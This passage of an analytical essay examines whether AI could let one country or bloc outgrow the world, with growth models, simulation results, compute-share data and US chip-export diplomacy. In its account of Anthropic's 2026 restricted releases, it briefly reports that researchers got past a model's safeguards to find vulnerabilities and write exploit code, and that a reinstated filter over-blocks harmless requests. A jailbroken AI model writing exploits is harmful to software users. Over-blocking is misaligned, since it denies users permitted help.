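Tom Davidson gives the simplest version of the argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can. A country with AGI could turn output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. If its growth rate is proportional to its output, then

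Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Take k = 1 and two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1. At t = 0.4 the first produces 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the second 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67, so a lead of 2 to 1 has become 6 to 1. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the lead would still be 2 to 1. At t = 0.5 the larger country's output becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe growth before some physical limit takes hold.

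Whether the lead widens depends on how an economy's growth rate changes with its size. Davidson's equation solves dY/dt = kY^p with p = 2, and exponential growth is the case p = 1. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as an economy gets bigger, and proportional leads shrink. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the same two countries produce 41 and 36 at t = 10. Nobody can measure p for an economy run by AGI.

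History gives some support for a value above 1. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years and attributes this to a loop in which more output supported more people, who improved technology. The loop broke when families began having fewer children as they grew richer, and growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years. AGI would restore the loop, because more output could again produce more labour. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes such models as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

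### Trade, supply chains and copying

Because countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it traded with nobody while the rest of the world traded freely, the rest of the world would grow faster under the equation. With k = 1 and starting sizes of 0.25 and 0.75, the rest of the world would go from 3 times the size of the American economy to 9 times by t = 1. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

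Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. Eight times the current American share of 25 percent would be 200 percent, so the estimate only makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain never came near half of world output, but the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

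No country makes everything it needs. American chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output would still produce more than all the others combined. It could threaten such a break to get favourable terms of trade, or it could cut its ties gradually and lose less output. But the leader could lose a larger share of its output than the other countries. If it started with 60 percent of world output and lost two-thirds of it while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would produce the same amount.

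Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a lead becomes lasting dominance, because followers can imitate what the leader has to invent. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, which made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can train their models on the output of any model they can buy access to, and anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make, which would lower the country's output now to raise its share of world output later.

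Adding copying to the equation shows how fast it has to be to shrink a lead. Suppose copying closes the gap between two economies, measured in logarithms, at a rate d. While the two are of similar size, the gap changes at a rate of about g − d, where g is their growth rate, so it shrinks as long as d is larger than g. Slow copying is enough when economies grow by 3 percent a year, but at 30 percent a year copying would have to be ten times as fast. Copying may also speed up, because AI that helps a leader invent should help a follower imitate.

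The last objection is that forming a bloc could set a precedent for splitting it. If 51 of 100 equal partners form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Partners who see this coming might refuse to start. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

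The essay tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might make such an effort, as might the United States and its allies by extending their controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries. Davidson thinks many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader claimed most of the energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 60 percent of that energy.

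### RAND's model of the gap

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, represents copying explicitly. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that feeds on itself until rivals can no longer catch up. The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and tracks three gaps between them in logarithms: the quality of their AI (x), how much AI labour their economies use (z), and their hardware (h). Leaving out the leader's initial head start, the gaps change according to

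dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = λz·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λh·h + μ·y

Each λ is the rate at which a gap changes by itself. A value of −0.14 a year means that the gap halves in about five years, as followers imitate and invest. β measures how much a country's use of AI improves its AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. (This ρ is not the diffusion speed in the earlier equation for imported AI.) τ measures how much a hardware shortage slows the spread of AI. μ measures how much of a lead in income per person, y, turns into a lead in hardware.

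Sytsma divides the possibilities into four cases.

| | Enough hardware | Hardware shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds fast | Better AI and wider use can reinforce each other | The shortage limits use, unless the leader's income buys enough new hardware |
| Investment responds slowly | The same loop, but income gaps open more slowly | Hardware, learning and other investment can reinforce each other after a delay |

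With enough hardware, the gaps shrink if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz is greater than βρ, meaning that the forces closing the gaps are stronger than the feedback loop between better AI and wider use. A gap can therefore grow even when AI does not improve itself and knowledge leaks steadily to the follower.

A hardware shortage can keep the follower from falling further behind. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, every λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plenty of hardware, the gaps would grow because βρ (0.08) is greater than λx·λz (0.0225). In a shortage, extra demand for AI can't raise its use, so ρ drops out. If investment responds fast, the gaps then grow only if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). Here βμ is 0.01 and λx(λh + μ) is 0.015, so the gaps shrink, but they take about 32 years to halve.

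### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. The table shows results after 20 simulated years, averaged across both halves.

| Head start | Gap shrinks (percent of runs) | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader at least 100 times as rich per person |
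|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 | 36 | 42 |
| 6 months | 21 | 30 | 49 |
| 12 months | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| 24 months | 21 | 19 | 60 |

A longer head start made the eventual gap larger but had little effect on whether the gap grew. Leaders in the middle group were on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, a smaller advantage than "decisive" suggests.

The leader became 100 times as rich in 2,024 runs. In 96 percent of these, λx was positive, meaning that better AI helped the leader build still better AI. In another 80 runs (4 percent), the cause was the loop in which income buys hardware, and in two runs it was the loop between better AI and wider use.

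These shares mostly reflect the range Sytsma chose for λx, −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of the random draws are therefore positive, and within the ranges used a positive λx always makes the gap grow. In the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, the gap shrank more than half the time and reached 100-fold in only about 5 percent. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that λx is positive, meaning that AI progress feeds on itself, would get about a 13 percent chance of a 100-fold gap from the same model, compared with 51 percent in the published runs.

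The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast as its recent pace, that half of this progress matters, and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up stays with the leader. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1. The calculation also gives the speed at which a gap widens, whereas λx multiplies the size of the gap, so the result equals λx only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good.

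The other ranges also favour growing gaps. The fastest catch-up they allow gives λx·λz = 0.108, while βρ averages 0.25. Sytsma says there is no precedent from which to estimate β or ρ. Because the model works in logarithms, a gap that feeds on itself soon becomes enormous. If the logarithm of a 50 percent lead grows at a rate of 0.15 a year, the lead reaches about 3,400 to 1 after 20 years. Sytsma notes that the gap would level off at some very large size if catching up became easier as the gap widened.

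Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and data centres, while "ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

| Policy | AI progress feeds on itself | Weak | Medium | Strong |
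|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30 | 68 | 93 |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 10 | 15 | 19 |

In runs with self-improving AI, strong denial succeeded about 25 percent of the time if it started early, roughly twice its success rate at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. That conclusion fits these runs better than the runs without self-improvement, where tripling the force raised the success rate from 30 to 93 percent even at a fivefold gap. A poorer follower could carry out denial only if it controlled something the leader needed, as China controls critical minerals.

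### Where absorption enters the model

Sytsma names absorptive capacity as one determinant of λx, and it can decide whether a follower ever catches up. Suppose there is enough hardware, λz is −0.2 and βρ is 0.05. A follower with λx at −0.30 catches up, because the product of λx and λz is 0.06, which is greater than βρ. With λx at −0.10, the product is 0.02 and the follower falls further behind.

Absorption also enters through z, the gap in how much AI labour each economy uses. In the simulations, the leader always started ahead or level in both use and technology. But a country could plausibly lead in technology and trail in absorption. The modest American ranking in AI use suggests as much, although breadth of use is a poor measure of z.

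Suppose, in that case, that the leader's AI is 35 percent better, but the follower uses AI so much more that it has 65 percent more effective labour. With fast investment, the follower starts out about 22 percent richer. If β and ρ are 0.4, λx and λz are −0.2, and there is enough hardware, the follower is about 72 percent richer after five years. It also has the better AI, because it learned more from using it. In this version, the feedback that was supposed to entrench the inventor favours the country that absorbs AI better, as Ding's history would suggest. The result depends on a large β, which means that using AI teaches a country to build better AI. A country that uses a foreign company's model may not learn much, since the company gets most of the data.

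The model leaves out much of what makes absorption hard. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of technicians, managers or manual skill never holds a country back. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that human bottlenecks matter less as AI use grows. That is true only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is above 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated this elasticity at 0.25 for software. At that value, a 10 percent increase in AI labour adds about 5 percent to effective labour when AI does as much work as people do, but only 1 percent when it does twice as much. Gaps in AI use would then matter less over time.

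The model also has only one good, so no country can specialise in chip-making machines or medicines. It has no trade in goods or services, so a follower can't benefit from cheap imports made with AI or sell the leader something it needs. It also leaves out population, which total power depends on.

### The permanent periphery

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht describes what falling behind would be like for countries that build no frontier AI. He assumes that AI progress continues, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that power goes to whoever uses the best AI most effectively. Americans could then vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. Citizens of other countries would have no such vote, but they would still face competition from cheaper foreign products and attacks by criminals using AI.

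Decline in this scenario is relative. Suppose a middle power and the leader start with equal incomes, and the middle power grows by 2 percent a year while the leader grows by 5 percent. After 30 years the middle power's income is 81 percent higher than it was, but only 42 percent of the leader's. Its people live well by today's standards, and Leicht worries that governments might find this acceptable. But the country's exports would buy a shrinking share of what the world produces, and it would have little military or political weight.

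Leicht thinks the most likely route to this outcome is protection. A government worried about dependence favours domestic AI, which is worse than the best foreign models. Its firms then work with worse tools and lose customers abroad, so the government extends protection to them as well. Each step makes reopening more painful. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later returned to world markets successfully, but they were then growing faster than the rest of the world, and an ageing European economy probably would not be.

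He argues instead that countries should get access to the best American models, for example by hosting American data centres, and make it easier for workers to change jobs. They should also strengthen their hold on goods that AI makes scarcer, such as chip-making equipment, precision manufacturing and medicines. This last suggestion favours complex economies such as Germany, Italy and Japan, which already have the manufacturing skills, and would be much harder for Chile or Nigeria to follow.

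The essay offers reasoning and historical comparisons but no estimates, and much depends on how much the best AI matters. Leicht argues that training costs will push imitators further behind, and that in cyber defence or financial trading, whether a model is good enough depends on what a rival has. The second point is strong in those fields but weaker in most of the economy, where a hospital or a furniture maker can benefit from a model several months old. Leicht also thought Chinese companies were giving up on open models, but in early December the best open model was still Chinese.

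### The case for convergence

Davidson's essay makes the best argument for convergence. After AGI, the United States would have abundant AI labour, but that labour is worth most when combined with people, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American companies would therefore compete to sell it abroad. Their AI might show workers in a German factory how to use the factory's existing machines to build better ones, such as robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. Davidson expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States, even if the country has a large lead in AGI. It would then be very hard to prevent other countries from learning the new technology.

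How much Germany would gain depends on the number of sellers. Suppose AI adds $100 to the value of a factory's output and costs $5 to run. A single seller could charge nearly $100, but competition among several would push the price down towards $5, and the factory's owners, workers and customers would keep most of the gain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google currently compete at the frontier, and open-weight models limit how much any of them can charge for older capabilities.

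*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI could make a few countries pull away from the rest, as happened in the Industrial Revolution. Its data show a large American lead in the inputs to AI, but much smaller leads in the models and in their use.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China |
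| Share of the world's AI computing power, May 2025 | About 74 percent in the United States |
| Lag behind the American frontier, 2025 | 11 months for Israel, last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200 |
| Share of traffic to ChatGPT's website, November 2025 | 19 percent from the United States |
| Share of generative AI use, 2024 | 50 percent in middle-income economies, under 1 percent in low-income ones |

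The computing figure is uncertain because it comes from a data set that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Private investment figures also understate China's effort, since its public spending on AI was an estimated $56 billion in 2025.

The paper sets AGI aside and never directly answers its own question, but the forecasts it collects suggest an answer for AI short of AGI. The forecast gains in output range from about 1 percent to 45 percent over ten years. If the United States alone got the 7 percent gain that Goldman Sachs predicts for the world, it would pull ahead by 0.7 percent a year. With a 45 percent gain, it would pull ahead by 3.8 percent a year, a large gap but far short of Davidson's scenario.

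The economists argue that AI investment, which added 1.3 percent to output at an annual rate in the first half of 2025, seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. This argument is weak because a new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later uses it productively. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the US president's April 2026 economic report, repeats the argument almost unchanged.

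Alonso and colleagues (2022) used a model of divergence to estimate a long-run American gain of 4.7 to 19.5 percent. The high figure applies if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, because many poor countries compete by offering cheap labour.

Convergence could fail even if existing factories stay where they are. Davidson asks whether American companies could buy up the world's factories, or instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy new technology. A German plant could then produce a lot while its engineers learned little. New robot factories might also need so few workers that companies could build them wherever energy is cheapest, and Germany's existing plants would lose their value. In earlier centuries, European trading companies competed for Asian and American goods, but they often used force to keep the gains.

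The argument also applies only to countries that have factories. Economic complexity should be a better guide here than it is to chatbot use, because it reflects where complex manufacturing happens. Foreign-owned assembly plants in Hungary or Mexico make the index a poor measure of local know-how, but they would be an advantage if AI needs plants and trained workers. Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have few of either, and could fall further behind while industrial countries converge.

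### A state, a bloc or a company

A bloc looks better placed to dominate than any single state, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and make most of the equipment needed for advanced chips. The bloc is harder to direct than a single government because its members have to agree. To dominate alone, though, the United States would first have to double its share of the world economy, probably while trading with the countries it meant to outgrow.

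A company would find lasting dominance the hardest to achieve. Davidson considers one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and needs to own more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that just after AGI, capital would take about a year to double, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note he called the scenario more plausible than he first thought, because AI might improve a great deal before the company began to build. A company would be better than a country at keeping its technology secret, but its own government would have strong reasons to stop it from becoming dominant.

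The wealth AI creates could belong to people outside the country where it is produced. If an American company owned a robot factory in Germany, the factory's output would count towards German GDP, but the profits would belong to the company's shareholders, wherever they lived. The German government could tax the factory or, in a crisis, seize it. In Sytsma's model, AI gradually takes over the share of income that now goes to wages, so who owns and taxes AI would matter more than who owns and taxes factories does today.

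Economic dominance would not automatically bring political control, and Sytsma does not claim that it would. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's and roughly a thousand times that of North Korea, but the United States can't dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. A much richer country might eventually find a way to destroy or block those weapons, but until then it could not safely attack nuclear-armed rivals, even with a 100-fold economic lead.

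## Compute, access and the diplomacy around them

A richer country can refuse to sell to its rivals even if it cannot dictate to them by force. Most countries get their AI chips and strongest models from American companies, and the US government can stop those sales. Compute diplomacy means supplying or denying chips, data centres and model access as a tool of foreign policy.

### Who has the compute

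Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks AI chips through customs records and estimates of China's own production. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* covers all kinds of data centres, and THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports their capacity as 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China, together about 86 percent of the world total.

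| Share of the world total (percent) | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72 | about 10 | about 18 |
| Capacity of all data centres | 54 | 32 | 14 |

The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the second includes data centres that run websites and bank records. Still, the difference suggests that China is short of good chips but has plenty of buildings and electricity. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average. 何 also reports that the American share is growing, and that the United States accounted for 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026.

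Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. China's biggest sites are also small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

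Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, so a country can host a lot of compute whose owner must obey American law.

Electricity limits how fast anyone can add compute. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) put the largest American technology companies' 2026 compute spending at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP. They warn that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly constrain American projects, while Gulf states offer energy and capital.

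Cheap electricity gives a country only a small cost advantage in producing compute. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026) models 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 percent between them, because hardware is most of the cost and its price is much the same everywhere. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and building, costs $60,000, or about $2 an hour to own, and draws 2 kilowatts. Lowering the price of electricity from 10 cents to 4 cents a kilowatt-hour would cut the chip's electricity cost from 20 cents to 8 cents an hour, saving about 5 percent of the total cost. If lenders distrust the government and charge an extra 3.5 percentage points of interest, that would cancel the saving, assuming half the loan is outstanding on average.

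The speed of connecting a data centre matters more than the price of its electricity. If the same chip lasts five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes $12,000, more than the cheap electricity would save in eleven years. A Gulf state that can connect a data centre two years sooner than Virginia can therefore offer something valuable even if its electricity costs the same.

### American policy since 2022

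In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the department did not tighten the limits until October 2023. The delay mattered because, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on one of those chips, the H800.

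The 2023 rules also covered the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, partly out of concern that chips sold there would end up serving China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Lennart Heim points out that a customer can use a chip without possessing it by renting time on one in Malaysia or elsewhere. American rules still generally allowed Chinese customers to do this in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

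In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips. The United States and 18 close partners could buy them almost freely. About two dozen countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. The remaining countries, more than a hundred, could each buy up to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents until 2027, though trusted companies could apply for more.

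The tiers were based on alliances and the risk that chips would be resold, not on how well each country could use them. Switzerland and Singapore, two of the world's five most complex economies, were in the same tier as Chad, which ranks last. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It then negotiated large sales country by country.

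President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of that announcement and flew on to the Emirates, where the American and Emirati governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. The country had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion. Approval for the chips took until November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, subject to security conditions.

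An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export American AI in packages. Groups of companies propose a bundle of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for a particular market, and the government helps with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. This programme comes closer than any other American policy to helping with absorption. It supplies parts that a country with few engineers would struggle to assemble, but a ready-made application for a health ministry still needs clinics that use it.

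In December 2025, Trump loosened policy towards China by agreeing to let Nvidia sell it the H200, a stronger chip than earlier rules allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Beijing then limited Chinese companies' purchases, and Nvidia paused production, according to the newsletter Chip Briefing (2026). Epoch AI reported that by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least on paper, and that Nvidia was preparing to ship the H200 after all.

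At the end of 2026, the controls on China still hold back its chipmakers, as Epoch AI found in September, but Chinese companies can rent compute abroad. Other countries depend on licences and agreements that the US government can revise, and they have known since June that it can restrict models as well as chips.

### China's offer

China can offer other countries much less compute than the United States can. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Chinese companies want nearly all of Huawei's output. In 2025 Huawei reportedly offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a few thousand chips. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of them, then withdrew the statement. The Commerce Department had just warned that using Huawei's chips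 could violate American export rules.

China is stronger in infrastructure that doesn't need the best chips. Huawei has built phone networks across Africa and Asia, and Alibaba and other Chinese firms run cloud data centres in several developing countries. Using Chinese suppliers can conflict with getting access to American technology. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 said it would phase out Chinese equipment.

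Open-weight models are the most valuable part of China's offer, since users can keep them whatever Beijing or the developers later decide. They bring China influence but little revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so some may eventually stop giving their best models away. Chinese models also avoid or slant some political subjects, which matters more in schools than in factories.

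### Two restricted releases

Foreign users had less access than Americans to a frontier model twice in 2026. The first model was Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, which Anthropic itself limited to about 50 organisations. Its launch page described it as a "gated research preview". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose partners based on how much damage an attack on them could do, and gives no rule about nationality.

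In practice, Americans got access first. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that large US banks had the model before European ones, and that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted equal access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British banks would get it next. The technology news site The Next Web reported that no European government had access and that the White House had spent weeks blocking a plan to add about 70 organisations. Anthropic's account mentions working with the government but no such block. On June 2, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

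The US government imposed the second restriction, which was explicitly based on nationality. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

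Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

The fullest account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing them down. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could write the same code. If so, the order could not have kept that ability from foreigners.

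Allies got no special treatment. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the White House told Britain there was "zero chance" of an exemption, and that French leaders called for more support for the French AI developer Mistral. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had received Mythos at the start of June, but The Next Web describes the agency both as still negotiating for access and as one of the bodies cut off.

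The dispute ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), all of them American according to Anthropic. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that neither model still needed an export licence (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order, with a stricter filter that also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing.

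Foreign customers can still use Anthropic's general model, and the newest version, Claude Fable 5.2, is on open sale. Anthropic still restricts its Mythos line, though it does so by vetting partners. In September, it released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

If the ban had lasted, foreign firms could have fallen back on Anthropic's older models or on open-weight ones. If the usefulness of AI grows at a continuously compounded rate of 50 percent a year, a country using the best open model, which lags by 93 days, would be at e^(−0.5 × 93/365), or 88 percent, of the frontier. In the earlier example with the same growth rate, weak absorptive capacity kept a country at 50 percent and strong capacity at 80. By this rough comparison, a ban on the best models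 would do less harm than poor absorption, except in fields like cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model. The country would still need access to enough compute to run the fallback model.

The shutdown also shows that such an order can hurt the country that issues it. Anthropic had to cut off its American customers too, which gave the government a strong reason to settle. If AI companies learn to verify their users' nationality, the next order could affect only foreigners.

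### Whether bought compute can stand in for know-how

The least that a country needs to get work out of AI is compute to run the models and organisations that are ready to use them:

U = min(K, N)

The number of AI tasks a country can complete each day is limited both by its available compute and by how many tasks its firms and ministries are ready to hand over and check. If the compute can run 10 million tasks a day but firms and ministries are ready for only 2 million, more chips add nothing at home, and their owner can only rent them out. If the numbers are reversed, the country can rent the missing compute from abroad, as long as someone will sell it. Readiness to hand over and check tasks is much harder to import.

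The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the obvious places to look for an exception. The Emirates lead the world in the share of people using AI, but they already led in 2025, before the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus was due to open, so the campus can't be the reason. Saudi Arabia is also buying many chips, but only about 30 percent of its working-age people used AI in early 2026, almost the same share as in Germany. Nobody has yet published good measurements of output gains from AI in either country.

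The Emirates have also acquired some know-how by hiring from abroad. Nearly nine-tenths of their residents are foreigners, many of them engineers and managers trained in other countries. This works for a small, rich state, but Germany or Japan could not recruit most of its workforce abroad.

Compute can still bring in money. At 2 kilowatts a chip, a 1-gigawatt campus holds 500,000 chips. Renting them out around the clock at $2.50 an hour each would bring in about $11 billion a year. Replacing $30 billion of equipment every five years costs $6 billion a year and electricity about $0.4 billion, which leaves $4.6 billion for investors, staff and taxes, or a little under 1 percent of the Emirati economy. Five gigawatts would bring in four or five times as much if rents held up. These prices are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a small state could earn a useful income from hosting AI. Like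 oil revenue, that income can grow without any local firm changing how it works.

Germany and Japan have the opposite mix. Japan's main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. That is less than a fifth of the number of newer chips that G42's licence covers. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 chips. Companies in both countries own or rent additional chips. A larger national data centre would not fix the lack of AI skills that firms reported to the European Central Bank.

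Compute would become the limit in Germany or Japan if Washington cut them off, if a world shortage drove prices up, or if their firms became ready to hand agents far more work than they do now. Compute could also come to produce know-how, if cheap agents do the work of the engineers and managers a country lacks. This would show first in the Gulf, where non-oil firms would start to export, at a profit and with their own staff, goods they had never made before. Until that happens, the evidence favours the view that countries with know-how can usually buy compute, but that compute has not yet given countries the know-how they lack.

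### What each side has to bargain with

| | Main assets | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier models, chip designs, most of the compute | Taiwanese factories, Korean memory, Dutch machines, electricity |
| China | Critical minerals, electricity, open-weight models | Foreign memory and chipmaking machines |
| Taiwan | Makes nearly all advanced AI chips | American customers and protection |
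| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | American and German parts |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | American chip designers as customers |
| Germany and Japan | Lenses, lasers, chemicals and tools for chipmaking | Foreign models and chips |
| Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Energy, capital, quick construction | American export licences |

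One Taiwanese chipmaker makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind today's models (Stanford HAI, 2026). Memory may be the clearest bottleneck, because Huawei's prospects depend so heavily on it. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply chain.

A country can be home to a bottleneck company without controlling it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits the supply chain into 137 elements. It links Swiss companies to nine of them, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while four are produced in Vietnam. A government can put pressure on a head office or inspect a factory, but neither guarantees that it decides who gets the goods. The Dutch government stopped ASML from selling its best machines to China largely because Washington asked it to,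 and the American parts in those machines made it difficult to refuse.

Threats also take effect at different speeds. A supplier can cut off access to a model within hours. Chips already in a data centre keep working for years, so a ban on new ones takes effect slowly, and a factory can run its existing lithography machines for a long time if it can get spare parts. Minerals fall in between. China announced broad controls on rare earths in October 2025, when buyers had not yet found other sources, and within weeks China and the United States agreed to suspend those controls and some American ones for a year.

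Gulf states are in a weaker position than their wealth suggests. They need new American chips every few years, and their data centres are vulnerable to regional conflict. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes Iranian drone attacks on data centres, and Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Such a disruption would somewhat reduce American companies' capacity, but it would take away much of what the Emirates have to offer.

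### Choices for middle powers

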